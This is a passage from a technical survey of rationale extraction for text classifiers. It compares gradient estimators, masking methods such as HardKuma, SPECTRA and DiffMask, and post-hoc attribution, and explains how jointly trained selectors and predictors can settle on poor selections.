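$$s = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{a + \log u - \log(1-u)}{\tau}\right)$$

The mask entry $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives the word's vector multiplied by $s$. For a fixed $u$, $s$ is a smooth function of the logit, so backpropagation can run through it.

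The *temperature* τ sets how close $s$ comes to 0 or 1. With a logit of 0 and a draw of $u = 0.6$, the entry is 0.51 at a temperature of 10, 0.6 at 1, and 0.98 at 0.1. Low temperatures approximate a yes-or-no choice well, but they make the gradients uneven. Most draws land where the sigmoid is almost flat and pass back almost no gradient, while a few land on the steep part and pass back a very large one.

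The trade-off can be measured in the one-word example by assuming that the loss falls in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.2 as the entry goes from 0 to 1. The figures below are calculated from this assumption.

| Estimator | Average gradient | Standard deviation of one draw |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −0.200 | 0.30 |
| REINFORCE, baseline 0.6 | −0.200 | 0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | −0.133 | 0.06 |
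| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | −0.198 | 0.48 |

At a temperature of 1, the estimate is steady but a third too small. This error is called *bias*, and averaging does not remove it. At 0.1, the bias is almost gone, but the estimate is noisier than plain REINFORCE. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it during training, without reaching zero. One of their schedules goes from 1 to 0.5 in about 6,900 steps. Maddison and colleagues kept the temperature fixed and did not find lowering it important in their experiments.

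The *straight-through* form uses a hard mask for the prediction and the soft one for the gradient:

$$\text{forwards: } m = 1 \text{ if } s \ge 0.5, \text{ otherwise } 0 \qquad \text{backwards: } \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} \approx \frac{\partial s}{\partial a}$$

The predictor now receives real zeros throughout training, but the gradient comes from a different computation than the loss does. Maddison and colleagues observe that gradients from a soft mask are unbiased for the soft version of the task, whereas nobody had shown that straight-through gradients were estimates for any loss. They add that the straight-through method works well in practice, and it has remained in use. Dai and Goebel use it with a falling temperature and a penalty that pulls the rationale towards a target length, and *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (2024) uses it with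 a fixed temperature of 1 to switch input features on and off.

Jang and colleagues compared the estimators on handwritten digits. In one task, a network with two layers of 200 yes-or-no units had to predict the lower half of a digit from the upper half. The test loss was 72.0 with REINFORCE, 58.5 with the Gumbel-softmax and 59.3 with its straight-through form. In a second task, modelling whole digits, the losses were 112.2, 105.0 and 111.5, so the straight-through form was hardly better than REINFORCE. Maddison and colleagues compared their soft units with score-function methods, the family that includes REINFORCE, using carefully designed baselines. The score-function methods did better in networks with linear layers, in one case with a loss of 92.9 against 102.1. Soft units mostly did better in nonlinear networks, which are closer to a rationale extractor.

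### When soft training meets hard use

An extractor that trains with soft masks usually has to produce hard ones afterwards, since a user wants to know which words the predictor received. The hard mask can differ greatly from the soft one. Suppose the selector gives "light", "tan" and "head" an entry of 0.4 each. In training, the predictor receives all three words at reduced strength and can learn to rate the beer from them. In use, all three entries round down to 0, so the predictor receives none of these words.

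Small mask values do not hide a word either, because a network can learn to amplify a faint signal. A word at 0.05 may be as readable as one at full strength. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) notes in a footnote that only a true zero is certain to remove an input, and that any other value may leak information about it. Soft masks therefore do not guarantee that unselected text is excluded during training, and the predictor may come to depend on text that it will not have later.

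Maddison and colleagues point out that a yes or no carries at most one bit, while a number such as 0.37 can carry much more. If the extra information improves performance, training will push the network toward values in the middle. Rounding those values then lowers performance, a loss they call an integrality gap. For yes-or-no units, a temperature of 1 or below keeps the distribution from peaking between 0 and 1, which makes the gap less likely but does not rule it out.

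The same difficulty arises outside text, in networks built from logic gates. These networks conventionally train on weighted mixtures of gates, then keep one gate from each mixture. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies straight-through Gumbel-softmax so that training already uses single gates. It also argues on theoretical grounds that the added noise helps, because it favors solutions whose loss changes little when the weights shift, as they do in rounding.

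Training and testing also differ in how many words the model keeps. Paranjape and colleagues train with random soft masks, but at test time they keep a fixed share of top-ranked sentences, which makes the results repeatable. This selection uses only the order of the probabilities, so the predictor may receive a combination of sentences that was rare in training.

### HardKuma

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, looked for a distribution that produces exact zeros and ones and still lets gradients through. They begin with the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the range between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The selector outputs these two numbers for every word. Sampling then takes three steps, starting from a random $u$ between 0 and 1:

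$$k = \left(1-(1-u)^{1/\beta}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad t = l + (r-l)\,k, \qquad h = \min(1, \max(0, t))$$

The first step draws a value $k$ from the distribution. The second stretches the range slightly past 0 and 1, for example from $l = -0.1$ to $r = 1.1$. The third sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With α and β both at 0.5, a uniform draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $k = 0.036$, which stretches to −0.057 and becomes exactly 0. A draw of $u = 0.5$ gives an entry of 0.575, and a draw of $u = 0.9$ stretches to 1.076 and becomes exactly 1.

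A continuous distribution normally has no chance of hitting a given value exactly. Here everything below zero collapses onto 0, and the probability of that has a simple formula:

$$P(h=0) = F\left(\frac{-l}{r-l}\right), \qquad F(k) = 1-(1-k^{\alpha})^{\beta}$$

At the settings above, the entry is 0 in about 16 per cent of draws, 1 in 21 per cent and in between in 64 per cent. The selector can move probability towards 0 and 1 by changing the shape of the distribution. With both shape parameters at 0.1, only 24 per cent of draws fall in between.

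An entry clipped to 0 or 1 passes back no gradient from the prediction error, so the error trains the selector only through draws that land between 0 and 1. A word whose entry is almost certain to be clipped gets little feedback from the error, though the length penalty still applies to it at every step.

That penalty no longer depends on the draw. The expected number of kept words is the sum of $1 - P(h=0)$ over the text, which the system can compute and differentiate exactly, and the same holds for the expected number of switches. Bastings and colleagues use this to aim at a chosen share of the text. Instead of fixing the weight of the penalty beforehand, as in 2016, they let it adjust during training:

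$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{\text{weights}}\ \ \text{prediction loss} + \lambda\,(\text{expected share kept} - \text{target share})$$

The penalty for keeping words grows with λ, which rises while the selector keeps too much text and falls when it keeps too little. The constraint holds on average, not for each review. Bastings and colleagues tried the same method with the yes-or-no masks of the 2016 design, but it was unstable and sometimes led the selector to keep every word.

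They also re-implemented the 2016 extractor with REINFORCE and compared the two on beer reviews, with both keeping the same share of words. The table shows the percentage of kept words that were in a sentence about the right aspect.

| Method | Look (13% kept) | Smell (7% kept) | Palate (7% kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, re-implemented | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

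The improvement for palate is large, and the other two had little room for improvement. HardKuma also had a lower prediction error when both methods kept few words, though the difference shrank as they kept more. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose sentences fall into five classes from very negative to very positive, HardKuma reached 45.8 per cent accuracy with about 40 per cent of the words. REINFORCE reached 42.2 per cent, and a classifier that used the full text reached 47.4 per cent. HardKuma dropped more of the neutral words, which probably explains part of its lead over REINFORCE.

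Its masks can take fractional values in use. For each word, the system checks whether 0, 1 or a value in between is most likely, and a word with an in-between value enters at partial strength. Dropped words are completely absent, so the exclusion guarantee holds for them, but users cannot tell from a plain highlight that one word counted at 0.3 and its neighbor at 1.

### Selection without randomness

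Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, remove the random draw altogether. Their selector gives each word a score $s_i$, and a separate layer looks for the mask with the best total:

$$\max_{z}\ \sum_i s_i z_i + \sum_i r_i\, z_i z_{i+1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i z_i^2 \qquad \text{with } 0 \le z_i \le 1 \text{ and } \sum_i z_i \le B$$

The second term rewards keeping neighboring words together, and the budget $B$ limits the length. Without the squared term, the best mask would jump from one set of words to another as the scores changed, which is the original problem. The squared term makes the mask change gradually, so the layer has an exact gradient while still setting most entries to exactly 0.

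For example, suppose the words in "lovely amber colour but stale" have invented scores of 1.4, 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, with a budget of 2 and no reward for selecting neighboring words. The solution subtracts the same amount from every score, here 0.35, and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. The resulting mask is 1, 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0. It adds up to exactly 2 but includes three words, because "amber" and "colour" are only partly selected and together use 1 unit of the budget. If the score of "amber" rises slightly, its mask value also rises slightly.

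When the reward for neighbors is included, the layer uses the Viterbi algorithm, which goes through the text word by word and keeps only the best partial solution for each number of words selected so far. The number of steps grows with the length of the text times the budget. For 145 words and a budget of 14, the algorithm takes about 2,000 steps, while an exhaustive search would have to check about 10<sup>19</sup> masks with 14 words or fewer.

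Guerreiro and Martins trained every method five times from different random starting points. The REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax extractors often ended up keeping the whole text or none of it, so at test time they made these extractors keep the highest-scoring unbroken span of a set length. The table shows the mean of the five runs, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. Overlap is the F1 score against the text that people marked.

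| Method | Hotel ratings, F1 | Beer, overlap | Hotels, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.62 (0.34–0.72) | 0.35 (0.18–0.42) | 0.14 (0.12–0.15) |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 0.55 (0.34–0.69) | 0.41 (0.37–0.42) | 0.15 (0.14–0.15) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) | 0.42 (0.41–0.42) | 0.36 (0.29–0.48) |
| HardKuma | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
| SPECTRA | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |

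SPECTRA's main advantage is that its results vary little from run to run. On beer reviews, HardKuma produced the best rationales of all in one run and empty ones in another, so its average of 0.37 describes neither run well. On hotel reviews, HardKuma's average overlap was clearly better than SPECTRA's. The baseline, a moving average of past costs, did not make REINFORCE more reliable at predicting hotel ratings, even though it helps in the case of a single word.

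Removing randomness does not by itself make results stable between runs. Guerreiro and Martins also tested *fusedmax*, a form of attention that sets many weights to zero and needs no sampling but has no budget. On beer reviews it kept 3 per cent of the words in one run and 98 per cent in another. In a second experiment, which matched words between pairs of sentences, a Gumbel-based method that does use sampling varied no more between runs than SPECTRA's layer did. The budget seems to matter at least as much as the exact gradient.

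### One model in every role

The extractors so far pass the rationale to a predictor that must learn from it. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), by Marc Brinner and Sina Zarrieß, gives this up. A single transformer takes the full text and outputs both a label and, for every class, a mask with values between 0 and 1. It serves as selector and predictor in the same pass. The system then builds two altered texts for the correct class $c$:

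$$x^c = m^c x + (1-m^c)\,b \qquad\qquad \bar{x}^c = (1-m^c)\,x + m^c\, b$$

Here $b$ is the vector of the padding token, a filler without content. The first text keeps what the mask marks and fades out the rest, and the second does the reverse. The same transformer then classifies both texts. The loss is low if the class gets a high probability on the first text and a low one on the second. Penalizing a high probability on the second text pushes the mask to cover all the useful evidence.

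The gradient of this loss runs back through the second pass to the mask, then to the weights that produced the mask in the first pass. Training treats the weights as fixed in the second pass, so the transformer learns to classify only from unaltered texts. Because every step is a smooth blend, training requires no sampling.

The masks are also designed to favor phrases. The transformer outputs a weight and a width for each word, and the weight spreads to neighboring words, fading with distance. At a width of 3, which the training encourages, a word with a weight of 3 adds 2.15 to the word next to it and 0.79 to the one after that. The system sums the contributions at each position and applies a sigmoid to the total.

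Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on film reviews and on abstracts from invasion biology, where the task is to identify which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses. For the overlap scores, each method kept as many tokens as the annotators had marked.

| System | Films, task F1 | Films, overlap F1 | Abstracts, task F1 | Abstracts, overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design, rebuilt with transformers | 93.0 | 50.8 | 75.3 | 27.0 |
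| Separate network trained to copy computed explanations | 96.5 | 53.4 | 77.6 | 40.2 |
| Self-training | 97.5 | 54.4 | 77.7 | 41.6 |
| Trained on human marks | 98.0 | 62.6 | 73.0 | 50.9 |
| Random words | – | 31.2 | – | 22.2 |

The method predicts as well as an ordinary classifier, which scored 96.5 and 77.6. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute its small lead to chance differences between training runs. It beats the 2016 design slightly on films and by a wide margin on abstracts, where it can give each hypothesis its own rationale, while the older design has only one for all of them. The network that copies explanations of a finished classifier comes within 1.5 points of the method on both overlap scores.

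These results relied partly on human marks, because the researchers considered agreement with marked validation examples when choosing which version of each model to test. Training also takes longer, since it needs the extra pass and more rounds through the data.

The larger drawback is losing the guarantee that words outside the mask had no effect on the prediction. The classifier reads the full text, so those words may well have influenced the label, and the mask has to be tested to see whether it shows what the classifier relied on. The advantage is that the gap between training with a soft mask and using a hard one now affects only the explanation.

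The table compares how the methods compute a gradient. None of them determines the outcome of joint training, because the selector and predictor can reach a bad joint solution whether the gradient is exact or noisy.

| Method | Bias | Variance from sampling | Mask | Control of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (Lei and colleagues) | None | High, grows with the number of words | Hard | Fixed penalty per word |
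| REINFORCE with baseline | None | Lower if the baseline predicts the cost well | Hard | Fixed penalty per word |
| Gumbel-softmax (Paranjape and colleagues) | Yes, smaller at low temperature | Low at high temperature, high at low | Soft in training, hard in use | Prior in the loss, fixed share in use |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax (Dai and Goebel) | Yes, and no known loss that it minimizes | Also depends on temperature | Hard | Penalty towards a target length |
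| HardKuma (Bastings and colleagues) | None for its own objective | Some | Exact zeros and ones, some values between | Target for the expected share, self-adjusting penalty |
| SPECTRA (Guerreiro and Martins) | None for its own objective | None | Many exact zeros, some values between | Budget on the sum of the mask |
| Self-training (Brinner and Zarrieß) | None for soft masks, with the judging weights fixed | None | Soft; the label comes from the full text | Penalty on the average mask value |

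## How learned extraction differs from post-hoc attribution

*Post-hoc attribution* takes a trained classifier and, without changing it, scores every word in a text for its contribution to the output. Five such methods are in wide use, and they can give conflicting scores even for a two-word text.

Suppose the text is "lovely, gorgeous" and either word is enough for a positive verdict. Each word has a strength between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present). The classifier adds the two strengths and caps the sum at 1, so either word alone scores 1, the same as the full text.

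*Input gradients* measure how much the score would change if a word became slightly weaker or stronger. Here the strengths add up to 2, far above the cap, so a small change has no effect and both words get 0, even though they are the only words that support the verdict. In a real network, each word and its gradient are vectors, so the method reduces the gradient to one number, for instance by taking its length. Jethani and colleagues cite experiments in which gradient scores were often no better than a random ranking, and others in which networks with random weights produced maps that looked acceptable.

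*Integrated gradients* start from a neutral input, such as a row of padding, change it into the real text in small steps, and add up the gradients along the way. The score in the example rises until both words are at half strength and then stays at 1, so each word gets 0.5. The two values add up to the total change in the score, as they always do with this method. The result depends on the neutral input, and there is no obvious choice for text.

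*Occlusion* deletes one word at a time and records how far the score falls. Deleting either "lovely" or "gorgeous" leaves the other, which keeps the score at 1, so both words again get an attribution of 0.

*LIME* deletes words at random, records the classifier's score for each altered text and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the word scores. If the four possible versions of the example count equally, each word gets a weight of 0.5. The linear model then gives the full text a score of 1.25, which the classifier cannot output, so it only approximates the classifier even in this example.

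*SHAP* uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average amount a word adds to the score over all the orders in which the words could be introduced. If either of two words alone raises the score by 1 and the other then adds nothing, each gets 0.5, because each comes first in half the orders. A 64-word review has more than 10<sup>89</sup> orders, so Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of altered texts.

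A selector trained on such texts with a length penalty would keep one of the two words and drop the other, because keeping both would increase the penalty without reducing the error. The word it keeps accurately explains the output of a predictor that received only that word, but it would be a misleading explanation of the classifier above, which responds to both.

### Five differences

| | Input and integrated gradients | Occlusion, LIME, SHAP | Select-then-predict |
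|---|---|---|---|
| What the method explains | One output of an existing classifier | One output of an existing classifier | The output of its own predictor |
| Effect on the model | None | None | Two new networks replace it |
| Cost per text | One backward pass, or one per step for integrated gradients | One run per word for occlusion, thousands for LIME and Kernel SHAP | One pass through each network, which also gives the prediction |
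| Unfamiliar masked inputs | None for input gradients, half-faded texts for integrated gradients | Yes, texts with gaps | No, the predictor trains on masked texts |
| Guarantee | Integrated gradients add up to the change in output | Exact SHAP values add up in the same way | Unselected words do not enter the predictor |

Post-hoc attribution works on an existing classifier without retraining. Switching to an extractor usually lowers accuracy, as in the bottleneck experiments, where every task score was lower than with the full text.

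The fourth row gives the main technical objection to occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Jethani and colleagues point out that when a network is trained only on complete reviews, nothing determines what it will output for reviews with words missing. If the score falls when "Excellent" is removed, the word may have mattered, or the classifier may just handle the gap badly. An extractor avoids this problem because its predictor learns from masked texts throughout training. But the predictor is trained jointly with the selector that produces those texts, which makes encoding possible.

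A low attribution score (last row) does not show that the classifier ignored a word. Input gradients and occlusion both gave scores of 0 to words that decided the verdict.

### What the exclusion guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the predictor's output depends on the text only through the masked text. For a fixed predictor without random steps,

$$\text{mask}_1 \times \text{text}_1 = \text{mask}_2 \times \text{text}_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{prediction}_1 = \text{prediction}_2$$

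The predictor gives the same output for any two reviews that are identical after masking. Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that any unselected input "is guaranteed to have no contribution to prediction". This is true of the predictor but not of the whole system, because the selector reads the full text. Suppose the selector keeps only "good" in the text "very good", and the predictor outputs "positive". If someone replaces "very" with "not", the selector may now keep "not", and the predictor may output "negative". Changing an excluded word would then reverse the prediction, even though the predictor received only selected words both times.

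Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, want faithful explanations partly because without them nobody can tell whether a model exploits sensitive features such as gender. If an extractor judges job applications and its rationales never include a gendered word, the predictor did not receive one. But the selector received the full application, including any gendered words, and may have picked different kinds of passages for men and women.

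Even for the predictor, the guarantee holds only if the mask acts on the words before any network combines information from them. In a transformer such as BERT, every layer adds information from the surrounding words to each word's vector. Jain and colleagues warn that such a *contextual* vector may encode any or all of the other words in the text.

Suppose a network represents "good" as 1, "very" as 0.5 and "not" as −2, and one of its layers adds each word's neighbor to it. The value for "good" becomes 1.5 in "very good" and −1 in "not good". If a mask applied after this layer keeps only "good", that value still leaks information about the hidden word.

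| Text | "good" before mixing | "good" after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| very good | 1 | 1.5 |
| not good | 1 | −1 |

If the mask acts on the original numbers, the predictor receives 1 in both cases and cannot distinguish the texts. If the mixing comes first, the predictor receives 1.5 or −1 and can correctly classify the second text as negative. The user then sees a negative prediction with "good" as the only evidence and wrongly concludes that "not" did not affect the prediction. Preventing this requires masking the raw words and having the predictor compute its own vectors from the remaining words. The selector and predictor may share weights, provided the predictor starts from the masked text.

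### A new predictor for an old model: L2X and INVASE

A selector can also learn to explain an existing classifier, but another model has to score its selections during training. If the classifier scores them, it has to process texts with gaps. A new predictor can be trained on such texts, but the selections will then suit that predictor and perhaps not the original classifier.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a new predictor. Their method, L2X, first runs the existing classifier on a collection of texts, which need no labels, and records its class probabilities $P_m(y \mid x)$. The selector (they call it an explainer) gives each word a weight and makes $k$ random draws with the Gumbel-softmax. Two draws can land on the same word, so a sample may contain fewer than $k$ words. The new predictor $q$ receives the selected words, with zeros elsewhere, and tries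 to reproduce the recorded probabilities. Both networks train to maximize the average over all texts of

$$\sum_y P_m(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid \text{mask} \times x)$$

This objective is the cross-entropy used in joint training, with the sign reversed and the classifier's probabilities in place of the labels. After training, the selector runs once per text and keeps the $k$ words with the highest weights.

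L2X selected ten words from each film review, which averaged 231 words, to explain a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy. When the classifier received only those ten words, it made the same prediction as on the full review in over 90 per cent of cases. People who read the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 83.3 per cent reported for people who read whole reviews. When L2X selected a single sentence per review for a second classifier, people agreed with that classifier 77.4 per cent of the time.

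L2X was also faster than LIME and Kernel SHAP at explaining 10,000 examples of artificial data, even when Chen and colleagues included its training time.

The agreement figure is useful evidence because the original classifier did not judge the selections during training. The ten words clearly influence its output, but the figure does not show that the classifier relied on them when it also had the other 221. *Explaining by Removing*, a 2020 survey of methods that delete inputs, describes L2X as implicitly training a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first. According to the survey, the words with the highest weights are the most informative by mutual information only if the original classifier outputs the true class probabilities and the surrogate outputs the true probabilities given the selected words. The surrogate can also learn too much from the selector, and Jethani and colleagues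 later got L2X to classify digits from one selected pixel.

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) removed the fixed $k$. Its selector gives each input feature its own probability of being kept and draws each one separately, and training penalizes every feature kept. An example with scattered evidence can therefore have a longer explanation than one with a single informative feature. Because each draw either keeps a feature or drops it entirely, the selector learns with the score-function estimator and the full-input baseline described earlier. Yoon and colleagues call this an actor-critic method, a reinforcement learning term for training one model to choose actions and another to evaluate them. They report clearly better results than earlier methods on artificial and real data.

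### Masks for a fixed model: DiffMask

The other option is to keep the original classifier unchanged. Phillips, Goh and Hodas (2019), in *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability*, froze a trained network and used its internal features as input to a small mask network. They multiplied the original input by the mask and ran the result through the frozen network. They trained only the mask network, to keep the predictions accurate with as small a mask as possible. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 84.7 to 81.8 per cent. On predicting how well chemicals dissolve, the error fell slightly, from 0.846 to 0.831. The masks may have removed distracting input there, or the mask network may have done a little of the predicting itself. We can't tell which from the error alone.

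DiffMask, the method in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, also keeps the model fixed. It works as follows.

1. The trained model processes the full text, and the system stores the vectors from each layer.
2. At each layer up to a chosen depth, a small classifier votes on every word. A single vote to drop a word removes it.
3. The system replaces the dropped words with a learned filler vector, since a row of zeros may itself mean something to the model.
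4. The same model processes the masked text, and the system compares the new output with the original one.

Training adjusts only the small classifiers and the filler:

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min\ \sum_{\text{texts}} \Big[\text{words kept} + \lambda\,\big(D(\text{original output},\ \text{masked output}) - m\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and $m$ is the largest difference allowed. HardKuma lowers the prediction loss subject to a target selection length, whereas DiffMask shortens the selection subject to a limit on the change in output. Both use similar random gates, which can be exactly zero and still provide a usable gradient.

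The votes come from the model's own layers to avoid a problem that the researchers call *hindsight bias*. They trained a network to decide whether a row of digits contains more 8s than 1s, and it was right over 99 per cent of the time. An exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient input then kept a single 8, since one 8 and no 1s gives the same answer. But the other digits were dispensable only in hindsight, because the network had to count them to reach its answer.

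Using the vectors at the input layer, DiffMask could not drop any digit. One layer later, after the network had combined the digits with the question, DiffMask kept all the 8s and 1s and dropped the rest. This matched what the researchers verified by plotting the network's two-dimensional vectors. The average divergence from the known answer was 0.00 for DiffMask and between 0.18 and 0.27 for the four other methods.

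The same thing happened with a real question-answering model and the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The exhaustive search kept essentially only the answer and discarded the question. DiffMask kept the question, the word "practice" and several place names. It could drop "Santa Clara Marriott", the team's hotel, only after 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers. On a sentiment model, masking 46.3 per cent of the tokens left the F1 score nearly unchanged (38.3 against 37.9), so the filler did not seem to disrupt the model.

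Hindsight bias affects select-then-predict models differently. If a selector passes on only "Stanford University", the rationale is exactly the text the predictor answered from. But the selector must have used the question to find those words, and the rationale doesn't show that step.

DiffMask is an *amortized explainer*, meaning that it is trained once and then used to explain every later text. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* instead fits a new mask to each text. The method keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts the mask values step by step until the kept words strongly indicate the class and the remaining words do not. This takes hundreds of passes, or two to three minutes per text for the smaller standard BERT model. Explaining 10,000 reviews one after another would take two to three weeks.

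In return, the method needs no training set of its own, and it treats an unusual review the same way as a typical one. On film reviews, its overlap with human annotations was 0.473, compared with 0.425 to 0.436 for the methods at the beginning of this section. It also scored well in faithfulness tests that delete words, though Shapley values did better.

A shared network is faster, and it also has to find rules that work for many texts, whereas an optimizer fitting a mask to one text can exploit any shortcut that happens to preserve that one output. When the DiffMask researchers turned off amortization and fitted each mask separately, the results again resembled those of the exhaustive search. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* limits such shortcuts with smooth masks, added noise and a requirement that the discarded words not support the class.

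### Attribution as a teacher: FRESH

Jain and colleagues combined the two approaches in FRESH, which uses attribution scores to train a new select-then-predict system. Like L2X, FRESH starts with a trained classifier, but it is not meant to explain that classifier.

They trained a BERT model on the full texts and labels, then scored each word by either its gradient or the attention it received from BERT's classification token. For each text, they kept either the $k$ highest-scoring words or the $k$ consecutive words with the highest total score. A second BERT model then learned to predict the label from the kept text alone. An optional extractor can learn to predict which words the scores would select.

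FRESH does not present its first model's scores as an explanation, so they need not describe that model faithfully. It uses them only to choose the text the second model receives, and the guarantee that excluded text cannot affect the prediction holds for that second model. Each model trains separately in the ordinary way, which also avoids sampling and the gradient problem of joint training. But FRESH learns from the fixed scores as well as the labels.

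The table gives F1 scores on the task, averaged over five runs. It shows the best variant of each method, which slightly favors FRESH because FRESH had four variants and the others had two.

| Task | Share kept | Full text | 2016 design | HardKuma variant | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (sentiment) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| News (topic) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
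| Medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH came close to the full-text model on three of the five tasks, and its results varied less between runs. On film sentences, its scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.82, while those of the 2016 design ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the jointly trained methods. They often kept all the words or none, so Jain and colleagues had to cut the selections to a set length at test time.

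A trained extractor did no better than using the scores directly unless its training included human marks. Adding those marks produced a small gain on medical trials and none on MultiRC. The success of FRESH therefore came mostly from reasonable scores and a predictor trained on the resulting snippets, rather than from learned selection.

People who read only the unbroken snippets selected by FRESH classified 92 per cent of film reviews correctly, compared with 88 per cent for snippets from the 2016 design and 84 per cent for random snippets of the same length. Film reviews are easy to judge from any third of the text, which explains much of this accuracy. On MultiRC, accuracy was 69 per cent with FRESH, 57 per cent with the 2016 design and 65 per cent with random snippets.

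Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't readily show why it selected a particular snippet, or how the second model uses it.

### Explaining the data or explaining a model

L2X explains a classifier when its two networks are trained on the classifier's outputs, but the same networks become an ordinary extractor when trained on a dataset's labels. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) places L2X in the post-hoc setting because its targets come from a fixed model. *Hide&Seek*, a newer method of the same kind, is meant for both labeled data and the predictions of existing models.

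Liu and colleagues call the label-trained cooperative game between selector and predictor "data-centric", meaning that it explains the connection between a text and its label rather than the output of a specific model. They mention data cleaning as one use. The selected passages and their labels can form a new training set, without the irrelevant text that another model might learn from.

On this view, an extractor is the wrong tool for auditing a classifier already in use. The classifier in the earlier example rated the Partridge ale's appearance highly because of "Excellent", a word about its smell. An extractor trained on the same reviews might select "light tan head", which would correctly identify text that goes with a high appearance rating. But because the extractor does not use the classifier, its selection would hide the classifier's fault, which occlusion or DiffMask could find.

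The data-centric claim is harder to defend if it means that a rationale is a fact about the data. HardKuma's rationales for beer reviews ranged from excellent to empty across runs on the same data, so at least some of them depended on the training run. A rationale learned from labels shows which words helped one pair of networks predict the label. It is evidence about the data only if other runs and other networks select similar words.

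Advocates of self-explaining models argue that an explanation from a separate method may be wrong about the model, while a select-then-predict system bases its prediction on the text it shows. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards, and Liu and colleagues cite her in support of extractors.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) replies that the selector is itself an opaque neural network. The paper compares the rationale to the vector in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary image classifier. Both are condensed versions of the input, and the classifier's final layer predicts from the vector alone, yet hardly anyone would call that vector an explanation of the decision. A powerful enough selector could make the decision itself and encode it in the words it selects. The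 paper concludes that the selector should be interpretable as well.

The comparison is slightly overstated, because people can read a rationale but not a vector of 256 numbers. A user can notice that the selected words are about smell when the rating is for appearance, and a hyphen in place of a rationale is an obvious warning. But the reply refutes the simple version of the argument for extractors, because Rudin argues for models that people can follow from input to output. A neural selector and predictor have only one readable point, the rationale, between two opaque steps.

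*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* acknowledges that black-box selectors do not guarantee causally correct rationales, and proposes attention-based selection as a partial remedy. Attention is easier to inspect, but contextual vectors include information from nearby words, so a high weight on "good" may reflect the "not" beside it. Jain and colleagues raise this objection to attention maps in general.

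Jacovi and Goldberg suggest reversing the order, in a scheme that *This Reads Like That* (2023) summarizes as predict-select-verify. The model first classifies the full text. The system then adds words to a rationale until the rationale alone leads to the same prediction. The selector can no longer determine the prediction, because the prediction is made first. But the classifier has read every word, so there is no longer a guarantee that the excluded words had no effect on the prediction. A rationale that is enough to reproduce the prediction may also still be subject to hindsight bias.

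## How joint training settles on poor selections

Most extractors run the selector first and train it together with the predictor. If the selector starts with a poor selection, the predictor gets better at using it, which leaves less to gain from a different selection. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this problem *interlocking*.

### A trap for two models

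Suppose every beer review contains a good span, which describes the beer's appearance, and a poor one, such as the closing verdict on the beer as a whole. The selector can keep only one span, and the predictor can learn to use only one. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Predictor has learned the good span | Predictor has learned the poor span |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps the good span | 0.9 | 0.5 |
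| Selector keeps the poor span | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If both models have settled on the poor span, accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.5 when only one of them switches to the good span. If the selector switches, the predictor receives text it cannot interpret, and if the predictor switches, it has learned to use text it never receives. In game theory, this is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. The good pair is also an equilibrium, so which one training reaches depends on the starting point.

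The small steps that training takes don't help either. If the selector keeps the good span in 10 per cent of reviews, accuracy falls to 0.68, and the next updates move the selector back toward the poor span. This happens even if the predictor adapts immediately to every change in the selector. When the selector keeps the good span in a share $s$ of the reviews, the predictor can reach an accuracy of $0.9s + 0.5(1-s)$ by specializing in the good span, or $0.5s + 0.7(1-s)$ by specializing in the poor one. The table gives the higher of the two.

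| Share of reviews with the good span | 0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

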